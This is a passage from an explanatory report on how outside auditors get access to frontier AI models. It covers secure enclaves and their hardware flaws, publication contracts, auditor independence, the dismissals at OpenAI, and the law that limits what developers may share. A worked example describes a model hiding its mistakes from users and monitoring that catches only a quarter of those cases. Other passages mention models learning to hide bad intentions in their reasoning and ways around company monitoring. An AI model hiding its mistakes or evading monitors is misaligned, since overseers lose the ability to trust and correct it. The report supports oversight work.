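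A fivefold delay is tolerable for a few thousand prompts. More importantly, existing analysis software ran in an enclave without a redesign, on a model of nearly frontier size. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 prototype discussed below, had still treated enclaves' inability to use several accelerators at once as a limitation.

The test used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it did not show that the system can protect a secret model. It also did not show that the system helps an auditor find flaws. The analyses listed for the system do not include fine-tuning. An enclave could allow fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model would have to stay inside the enclave for testing.

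A closely related proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, similarly describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the layer that would give auditors useful measurements without exposing the weights as a design that still has to be built and tested.

### Hardware flaws and what attestation leaves open

The protection depends on the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this kind of protection. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, names three kinds of attack. Side channels reveal secrets through things encryption doesn't hide, such as how long an operation takes. In active attacks, someone interferes with the enclave as it runs. In memory aliasing, an attacker makes an unprotected address lead to the same memory as a protected one, and uses it to reach the protected data.

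Once someone reports a flaw, the parties can refuse any machine whose attestation shows the affected software. This protects later audits but does not recover weights already taken. Auditors also cannot inspect the chip's secret numbers or its lowest-level software, which is closed, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer. A leak of the secret numbers would break the chain of trust from the start.

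Such attacks are generally easiest for whoever controls the machine, so who bears the risk depends on who hosts the enclave. If the developer hosts it, a flaw mainly endangers the auditor's tests, because the developer already has the weights. A flaw in an enclave hosted by the auditor endangers the weights, so a developer would reasonably prefer to host.

The biggest models need a cluster of enclaves, which adds places to attack. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between accelerators in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

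Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but a developer could still load different weights from the ones its customers use, and better chips won't prevent this. McCann-Sayles and Verma claim that auditors "know they're testing the correct weights", but that is true only if the auditors can link those weights to the product. To provide that link, the developer could also run its public service in an attested enclave and publish a hash of the weights. Otherwise the auditor has to compare the enclave model's answers with the public API's, as with a downloaded model.

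**Zero-knowledge proofs** let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data or relying on a chip. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, run a test, and attach a proof that the weights behind the fingerprint produced the score. Because the developer runs the test, it would ordinarily see the test's contents. Charnock and colleagues list these proofs and enclaves as tools that might allow deeper access, but expect that both must become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale.

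### Comparison with onsite work and downloads

The table assumes that each method works as designed, except in the last column.

| Method | Tests possible | Secrecy of the auditor's tests | Risk that weights leak | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Most white-box tests, minus those the defences block | Low: the developer can see code and prompts | Low, if the developer limits outputs | Works on open models |
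| Flexible query on a mock model | Most white-box tests, but slowly | Low to moderate: the developer reviews the code | Low, if the developer limits outputs | Small pilot with GPT-2 |
| Secure enclave | Black-box tests; some analysis of activations and gradients | High for prompts, lower for code | Low, barring hardware flaws | Black-box on one small closed model; white-box on an open model |
| Onsite work | Any, if the developer allows it | Low: the developer keeps the logs | Low to moderate | In use, with limits on access |
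| Gated download | Any the auditor's computers can run | High | High, and permanent | No public case of a frontier model sent to an auditor |

Enclaves attract so much interest because they are the only option that does well on both secrecy and leak prevention. Onsite work is more widely used because it needs no new technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that developers have put in place.

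Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware speed. They cite Nvidia's own measurements, which show a slowdown of less than 5%, but don't report the slowdown in their pilot. A developer that wanted to go further could start by offering fine-tuning through a research API, since fine-tuning is the test with the strongest evidence behind it.

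None of the remote methods provides contextual access. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are there mainly to get that access, and no improvement in enclaves would replace them.

Enclaves could help a little with documents. A forum proposal, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, would put an openly available language model inside an enclave, where it could read a developer's confidential files and release only the answers that both sides had agreed to in advance. But either side could practise on an identical copy of the model beforehand and learn how to word its material so that the model gives the answer that side wants. The developer would have a better chance of doing this if it wrote the files.

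## Who controls what auditors publish

An auditor who reads internal documents and talks to staff learns many more trade secrets than one who only sends prompts to an API. Developers therefore ask for more say over what these auditors publish, and the contract determines how much they get.

METR wrote that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

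### What the contract terms do

Most agreements begin with a promise of confidentiality, in which the auditor agrees not to disclose what the developer shares unless the developer consents. Reuters saw a contract that applies this rule to published reports. Technology companies routinely ask the firms they work with for this promise, but in an audit it may also cover conclusions. For example, an auditor who learns from confidential tests that the company's monitoring misses most sabotage attempts may need consent to publish that finding, even though it contains no code.

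Developers also want to read a report before the auditor publishes it. If the developer has a right of prior review, it can comment, but the auditor decides what to change and can publish even if the developer objects. If the developer has a right of approval, the auditor can't publish until the developer agrees.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check for secrets and not interfere with its conclusions, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

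A right of redaction is narrower. The developer can remove particular passages but has to let the rest appear. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outsider can check redactions, although in this case Anthropic was redacting its own report. Anthropic gave METR the full text and the public version, and asked it to comment publicly on four points:

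- how much the company had removed, and what kind of material it was;
- whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons;
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's;
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. It asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic added some of this information to the public version.

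Such a check covers only text that a developer has written and then removed. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to judge, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

Conversations with staff need a separate rule because an employee may be mistaken or may be guessing about another team's work, and readers could take the remark for the company's position. OpenAI uses company attestation, in which the company formally confirms something an auditor learned from its staff. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this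 limits its conclusions.

Attestation keeps rumours out of reports, but it may expose the employee who spoke to Apollo. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only a few people knew it, OpenAI can probably work out who mentioned it. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for a document that shows the same thing before asking OpenAI.

Some findings also need to be published after a delay. If an auditor finds a way around a company's monitoring, publishing it before the company fixes the flaw would help anyone who wants to exploit it. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days and then publish whether or not it has acted. Without a deadline, a developer could block publication by extending the delay indefinitely. METR's *Updates* page dates its report on OpenAI's monitoring to 22 October, 72 days after the summer pilot ended, though writing the report must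 have taken some of that time.

Finally, an escalation clause lets Transluce appeal against redactions in the same way as refusals of access, going directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee if necessary. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. People with authority over OpenAI will therefore see any bad news, but the published terms don't require them to make it public.

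### The terms compared

The table compares four arrangements. METR's terms at Anthropic come from NDTV's report of Anthropic's announcement, and the others come from the auditors' descriptions.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer block a conclusion? | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, if it concerns an internal-only model; otherwise Transluce has editorial control | Yes, if it depends on non-public information |
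| What can the developer redact? | Information in narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
| What can the auditor tell readers about redactions? | That it disputes one, without revealing the content | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Not specified |
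| Can the auditor publish what staff say? | No attestation rule reported | With attestation or independent proof | Not described | Not described |

Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI may "request" redactions, but neither explains what happens if the auditor refuses. Transluce says redactions could prevent it from sharing the full evidence for its claims, which suggests a request is usually binding.

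### One finding under four contracts

Suppose an auditor tests a model that only the developer's staff can use. In 1,000 runs, the model hides a mistake from its user 80 times, and the developer's monitoring catches 20 of these. The auditor concludes that the monitoring misses three-quarters of such cases. An engineer also tells the auditor that the monitoring team has known about the problem for months. Assume each contract's scope covers this work.

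Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the public would learn METR's conclusion. Anthropic might be able to remove parts of the transcripts, for example if they revealed details of the model's architecture, but METR could tell readers that it considered the removal unjustified. METR could probably also report that Anthropic's staff had known about the problem, because Anthropic has no veto over findings about its practices.

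Apollo could publish the conclusion too, but OpenAI might redact the transcripts and figures as confidential evidence. Readers might then learn that the monitoring missed many cases, but not that it missed 60 out of 80. To report what the engineer said, Apollo would need an attestation or other proof, such as a dated error report. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could disclose the refusal, though presumably not the engineer's claim.

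Transluce couldn't publish any of this, because its agreement forbids publishing results on internal-only models. It could repeat the test on a released model. If that model hid a mistake in only 10 of 1,000 runs and the monitoring caught eight of them, Transluce's report would truthfully give a detection rate of 80%, even though the rate for the model OpenAI was using internally was 25%. The Safety and Security Committee would see both figures. Transluce has said it may tell the public if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it is unclear whether this also applies to results it cannot publish at all.

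Under the agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could stop METR from publishing any of the finding. If OpenAI later released the model, METR could repeat the test through the public API and publish how often the model hid its mistakes, but it still couldn't report what the internal monitoring had missed.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep results on unreleased models private, since they could reveal upcoming products to competitors. But auditors are embedded partly to find dangers before release, and a rule that covers every result on these models hides the findings that matter most for this. Apollo plans to publish a report that covers internal use, so OpenAI does not seem to apply the rule to every auditor. A better rule for Transluce would let it publish its conclusions about an internal model without naming the model or including details that reveal the product.

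### The October negotiations

These terms followed difficult negotiations. In September 2026, Amodei said that outside auditors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But in October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. As of 5 October, they said, the companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's position towards some auditors appeared to have changed by 8 October.

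Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that auditors it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new auditors, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let auditors disclose whether it had made major redactions.

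The terms that followed mostly match these replies. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR, a long-standing partner, but kept approval rights over SecureBio's review of its August risk report. OpenAI did not take approval rights over Transluce's full report, though its ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much broader than an ordinary redaction. Reuters' sources may still have been right about the earlier demands, since the companies may have changed their position during the talks.

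METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones describes METR's related proposal for alignment assessments as an attempt at a comprehensive way to understand the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do.

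METR's 2025 review of Anthropic shows why METR wants to question staff. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning. Such training can teach a model to hide those intentions. Anthropic first answered that pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

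METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it. Anthropic's full answers remain unpublished.

OpenAI's November terms meet METR's request for openness better than its request for private interviews. Apollo and Transluce can both describe the limits on their work, but OpenAI chooses or approves the staff they speak to. None of the published terms sets a deadline after which the auditor may publish even if OpenAI objects.

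### When auditors censor themselves

An auditor with full publication rights may still soften a report to keep its access. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that auditors know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR has been unusually frank about the terms of its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the text and received a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But each company could decide which of its non-public information appeared, and until it approved that information, it could leave the project without the public knowing.

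METR wrote that it offered this silent exit and accepted many redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided obvious comparisons between the companies. The report states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But METR decided what counted as important, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

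The report on the Hugging Face breach raises the same concern. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that they feared deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill to complete the work. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

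These admissions make METR's reports more credible, because readers know which pressures to allow for. They also show that an auditor can hold back even when no clause requires it to. A developer could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing access for several years, so that one harsh report would not end it.

### Payment and other business ties

METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, although developers cover the computing costs, which is itself a benefit. METR can afford this because donors promised it about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, an amount few other auditors could raise.

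Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success beyond the audit fee, and it could lose business too if its report frightened Anthropic's customers.

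Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that auditors are useful only if people can trust what they report, so independence and transparency are critical. Accenture can provide far more people than a non-profit, and its work may improve Anthropic's safety even if it isn't independent. But its favourable findings should carry less weight than METR's unless somebody without a stake in the partnership can check them.

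A group of auditors set out minimum conditions in an open letter in September 2026, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Tom's Guide reports that the letter also opposes embedded auditors having other significant business with the developers they assess, which would apparently exclude Accenture.

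Auditors who work for competing developers face a different conflict. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their employees watch embedded auditors, and barring auditors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring whole organisations in this way would shrink the already small pool of auditors who can do this work, and make it harder for them to compare companies and tell which practices are unusual. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such ban seems to apply to it.

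A less drastic solution is to limit which staff can see which files. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access, and most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. Such controls can fail. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

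The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has published a standard called AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and says METR staff contributed to it. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If other auditors do the same, readers can compare those conditions more easily. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer can still refuse the conditions it sets.

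### How financial auditors stay independent

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay their own auditors, so an audit can be credible even when the audited company pays for it, but in their case the law limits the relationship. Congress tightened the rules in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which in 2000 had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

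| Issue | Auditors of US listed companies | Auditors of frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | The developer |
| Who pays? | The company, which must disclose the fees | The developer, donors or the auditor itself |
| Can the auditor do other business with the company? | The law bans many services, such as bookkeeping, and most direct business partnerships | No general legal ban; the auditors' open letter opposes significant business ties |
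| Can the auditor work for competitors? | Yes, while keeping each client's secrets | Depends on the contract |
| Is there a cooling-off period? | If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the company within about a year, the firm generally can't audit it | Depends on the contract |
| Must the auditor's staff rotate? | The lead partner must leave the audit after five years | No general rule |
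| Who checks the auditor's work? | A public oversight board, which can inspect its working papers | No comparable US body |

Under these rules, an accounting firm could not ordinarily audit a company with which it ran a joint business group. Having a subsidiary lead the audit would not avoid this restriction, because the rules cover the firm's subsidiaries too.

Financial auditors publish a short opinion on the company's accounts but very little of their evidence, and they keep their working papers confidential. Investors can accept this partly because the company cannot edit the opinion and the oversight board can inspect the working papers. Redactions in AI audits would likewise do less damage if a body outside the developer could see the full evidence and confirm that it supported the published conclusions.

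A listed company that dismisses its auditor must also announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements, and the former auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Similar terms in AI audit contracts would prevent developers from withdrawing silently, as METR allowed in its pilot, but might make them less willing to volunteer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

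An auditor's right to publish is of little use if the company's employees are afraid to talk to the auditor. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a letter about OpenAI firing them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.

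Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any intellectual property, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on for a project between companies. All three fired employees believed that their work on safety was the real reason OpenAI fired them, and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

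OpenAI rejected this account. It said that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside auditors.

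Public evidence doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. It may be unable to say without revealing the information or risking a lawsuit. But both accounts suggest that contact with outsiders was part of the reason, and that is enough to make other employees cautious. Someone who is unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably say as little as possible.

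Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI continued the relationship, signing a new agreement with METR in November. The agreed work was narrower than METR had proposed, but nothing published links this to the dismissals.

Clearer rules would protect both the company and its staff. A contract could list what staff may discuss with auditors and through which channels, and bar the company from punishing anyone who follows those rules. Employees who answered an auditor's questions honestly would then have a written defence, and the company could still discipline anyone who sent trade secrets to a private account.

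### Whether a download leaves the auditor freer

An auditor with its own copy of a model doesn't need the developer's help to finish its work. The developer can't withhold transcripts until the last visit or cut off access when the results start to look bad.

Onsite access and gated downloads differ most when the auditor and developer disagree about what to publish. An onsite auditor's notes and data are on the developer's machines, so if the developer refuses to release them, the auditor leaves without its evidence. An auditor with a downloaded model already has the evidence, so to stop publication the developer would have to invoke the contract and perhaps defend its objection in court.

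A gated download still involves a contract. Because the weights are confidential, a standard non-disclosure agreement could give the developer as much control over the results as OpenAI had over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-2 contract was less restrictive, since OpenAI could refuse approval to publish only on safety grounds, and Google's AlphaGenome licence requires no approval. An onsite contract could include equally permissive terms.

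An auditor that also wants access to the developer's next model has the same reason as an embedded auditor to avoid offending the developer. A university researcher who needs only one model for one paper would probably feel this pressure less than METR, which depends on repeated access to several companies.

A download also supports fewer kinds of findings. In the example of the model that hid its mistakes, an auditor with the weights could show how often the model did this and might be free to publish the figure. The auditor could not discover that the developer's monitoring missed three-quarters of the cases, or that staff had known about the problem for months.

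## Laws that limit what a developer may share

A developer and an auditor can agree on who publishes what, but they cannot contract out of export controls, privacy law or insider trading rules. Trade secret law and legal privilege, by contrast, protect the developer, which can lose that protection by sharing carelessly.

### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same test. The weights of a closed frontier model easily have the necessary value, so a dispute would mostly be about whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

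A trade secret can stay protected after its owner shares it. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose a trade secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A confidentiality agreement creates that duty, which is why auditors nearly always sign one.

In 1991, the federal appeals court in Chicago let Rockwell, which made parts for printing presses, proceed with a claim against a competitor that had obtained some of its engineering drawings. Rockwell had given the drawings to outside manufacturers under confidentiality agreements, but let many of the manufacturers keep them after the work was done. The competitor argued that Rockwell had been careless. The court reasoned that precautions cost money and that the law does not demand perfect ones.

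By this standard, the escorts, issued laptops and logs of an onsite review are good evidence of reasonable measures. A download to one auditor should also pass if the developer checks the auditor's security and requires deletion. Sending the weights to hundreds of people who had only filled in a web form would be harder to defend.

No contract can restore a trade secret once it has spread across the internet. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because so many copies were already online. The court also said that a brief or obscure posting does not necessarily destroy a secret, so a developer that discovers a leak has a legal reason to act within hours.

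Neither American nor European trade secret law treats reverse engineering as theft. If an auditor lawfully holds the weights and uses them to work out how the developer trained the model, the developer can object only if a contract forbids it. A download contract therefore has to state what the auditor may do with such knowledge, without banning interpretability research.

#### Reporting suspected crimes

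Trade secret law also limits what a confidentiality agreement can suppress. In the US, nobody can use trade secret law to punish an individual for telling a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law. This protection has gaps that matter to auditors. It covers individuals but does not mention the organisations they work for. It applies only to claims under trade secret law, so a developer might still sue for breach of contract. It also requires a suspected violation, and a dangerous model may not break any law.

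The EU directive is broader. It protects people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the public interest, even if the conduct is legal, and it does not limit them to telling officials. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report a catastrophic danger only if they work on critical safety risks, so an outside auditor would probably not qualify.

In the US, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also protects auditors by forbidding anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. An auditor who discovered that a developer was lying to investors about a safety test could therefore tell the SEC even if the contract forbade it.

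### Export control

If a foreign national reads controlled source code on a screen in San Francisco, or an engineer explains a controlled method to them, US law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US green card holders and refugees do not count as foreign nationals.

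Whether such an export needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. Most technology can go to a British citizen without one. But a developer has to know every auditor's nationality to determine whether it needs a licence, which adds another step to screening onsite teams.

#### The January 2025 rule on weights

In its last week, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send these weights to any country. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations, roughly what 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in four months at 40% of their top speed.

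The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It did not restrict API access, because foreigners could benefit from a model that way without having the weights. It also exempted models with published weights, and any closed model less capable than the best published one.

The bureau would have presumed that it should refuse a licence for most countries. But organisations based in the US and 18 allies, including the UK, Germany and Japan, could have received weights without a licence if they met certain security conditions. Their employees could also have seen weights inside the US without one, since the rule exempted them from the deemed export requirement.

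Companies never had to comply with the rule. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until a new rule, effective on 19 November 2026, formally removed both the control on weights and its exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

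#### The letters to Anthropic

Meanwhile, the government had shown that it could restrict a model without a published rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

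Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and the company considered this bypass minor. The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test those safeguards before the launch. Under the order's wording, the institute's British staff could no longer have used the model, even through an API. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also apply to foreign contractors who use a restricted model indirectly, for instance through an internal tool. An embedded auditor could easily be in that position.

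A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. An Anthropic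 customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

#### The position now

As of the end of 2026, no export rule applies specifically to model weights. A developer still has to check whether the weights, code or documents it shares fall under an older export control, and it cannot send them to embargoed countries or to people on US blacklists. The government could also send another letter, so an audit contract should specify what happens to the work, and to any copy of the weights, if it does.

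The November rule mainly concerns chips and the remote use of computing power by companies based in China and some other countries. It affects downloads only because, according to Holland & Knight, advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for certain US-related parties. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which took part in Google's enclave pilot, might therefore be free to receive a model's weights but still need American permission for new hardware to run them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

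#### A British auditor in San Francisco and in London

Suppose a British citizen without US permanent residency works for a non-profit based in London. An American developer offers either to let her study a closed frontier model at its San Francisco office or to send the weights to her employer. The table shows how the legal limits on each option have changed.

| Rules | She studies the weights in San Francisco | Her employer receives the weights in London |
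|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule, as written | No licence, because her employer is based in an allied country | No licence if her employer meets the security conditions; otherwise a licence, which the government would presumably grant |
| Letter of 12 June 2026, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence needed, even to send a prompt | Licence needed |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Probably no licence, unless an older control or a new letter applies | The same, but sending the weights on to another country counts as a further export |

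The visit also involves less export if the auditor never sees the weights. If she submits a program and reads only its results, she may have received no technology. But an engineer who then explains the model's design to her may be exporting technology.

Her colleagues' nationalities matter too. Suppose one of them is an Indian citizen with no right to live permanently in Britain. The 2025 rule would have treated the two auditors alike in San Francisco, because it depended on where their employer was based. The ordinary rules depend on each person's citizenship and permanent residency, so the developer would have to check what it may share with India. The same question arises in London, because letting the Indian colleague read controlled technology there counts as exporting it again.

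### Personal data

Auditors may need to read users' conversations to learn how people misuse a model, and training data to learn what shaped it. Both contain personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consulting such data counts as processing it, so an auditor needs a legal basis even to read conversations on a developer's screen without taking a copy.

The most likely legal basis is a "legitimate interest". The developer or auditor has to identify the interest, show that the work needs the data, and weigh the interest against those of the people concerned. Safety is a strong interest, but showing that the work needs the data is hard. An auditor who can use anonymous counts to measure how often users ask for malware, for example, should not read the conversations. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion and sexuality, all of which people discuss with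 chatbots.

A contract has to define the auditor's role. If the auditor only follows the developer's instructions, it is a "processor", and the GDPR lists what the contract must contain. An independent auditor chooses its own questions and methods, which probably makes it a "controller" with its own duties to the people in the data. Sending European users' data to an auditor outside the EU also needs a legal route. The EU has approved the UK's level of data protection, and the usual route for American non-profits is the European Commission's standard contractual clauses.

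Removing names from user conversations may make them easier to share legally. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and a banking agency, that data labelled with a code instead of a name is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. But people mention their own names, employers and illnesses in conversations, so replacing the account name isn't enough to hide who they are.

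Downloads, unlike onsite work, raise the question of whether a model's weights are personal data. Models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year that a language model stores no personal data. On the board's view, sending weights to an auditor could count as sending personal data. A white-box auditor also has more ways than most people to extract that data.

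The US has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets a company share personal data with a contractor for a listed business purpose, if a written contract bans the contractor from selling it or using it for anything else. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids some online services from disclosing the contents of users' communications without consent, but it is unsettled whether this applies to conversations with a chatbot.

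Anthropic has tried letting outsiders learn from conversations without reading them. Starting in February 2026, it worked with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, none of them received raw transcripts or anything identifying a user. The data came only from Anthropic's consumer plans, and METR's share was from the coding tool Claude Code. This approach suits questions about common patterns, but an auditor investigating one serious incident would usually need the transcript. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't see customer data at all.

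### Unpublished facts that move share prices

An embedded auditor may learn that a company is delaying its next model or that a new system far outperforms its rivals. US law forbids trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to its source. Under the SEC's rules, agreeing to keep information confidential creates such a duty, so an auditor who signs the usual contract and then buys or sells the company's shares based on that information breaks the law. Passing the information to a friend who trades can also be illegal.

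The ban covers private companies as well as listed ones, because it applies to any share that people buy or sell. It can also cover other companies' shares. In 2024 a San Francisco jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading. He had learned that the drug company he worked for was about to be sold, and then bought options in a similar company. By the same logic, an auditor who knows that a developer will halve its chip orders should not sell shares in the chipmaker.

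The SEC's Regulation FD forbids listed companies from sharing important news selectively with investors and financial professionals. Most auditors are neither, and the regulation exempts disclosure to people who agree to keep the news confidential. Regulation FD therefore gives a company such as Google or Meta only a weak reason to refuse access. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation similarly allows disclosure in the normal course of a person's work.

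A company preparing to list its shares has more at stake, because investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out an important fact. A finding that the company's main model is unsafe could be such a fact. Because the company might have to disclose that finding sooner than it wished, it has a motive to postpone the audit until after the listing. An audit contract can reduce these problems by banning auditors from trading securities of the developer, its rivals and its main suppliers, and by fixing publication dates in advance. An auditor who downloads a model learns what it can do but little about the company's plans, and so has less market-sensitive information to keep confidential.

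### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company keep its confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. In the US, showing a privileged document to an outsider usually ends the privilege, even if the outsider has promised secrecy. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let a company show such a document to one outsider and withhold it from others.

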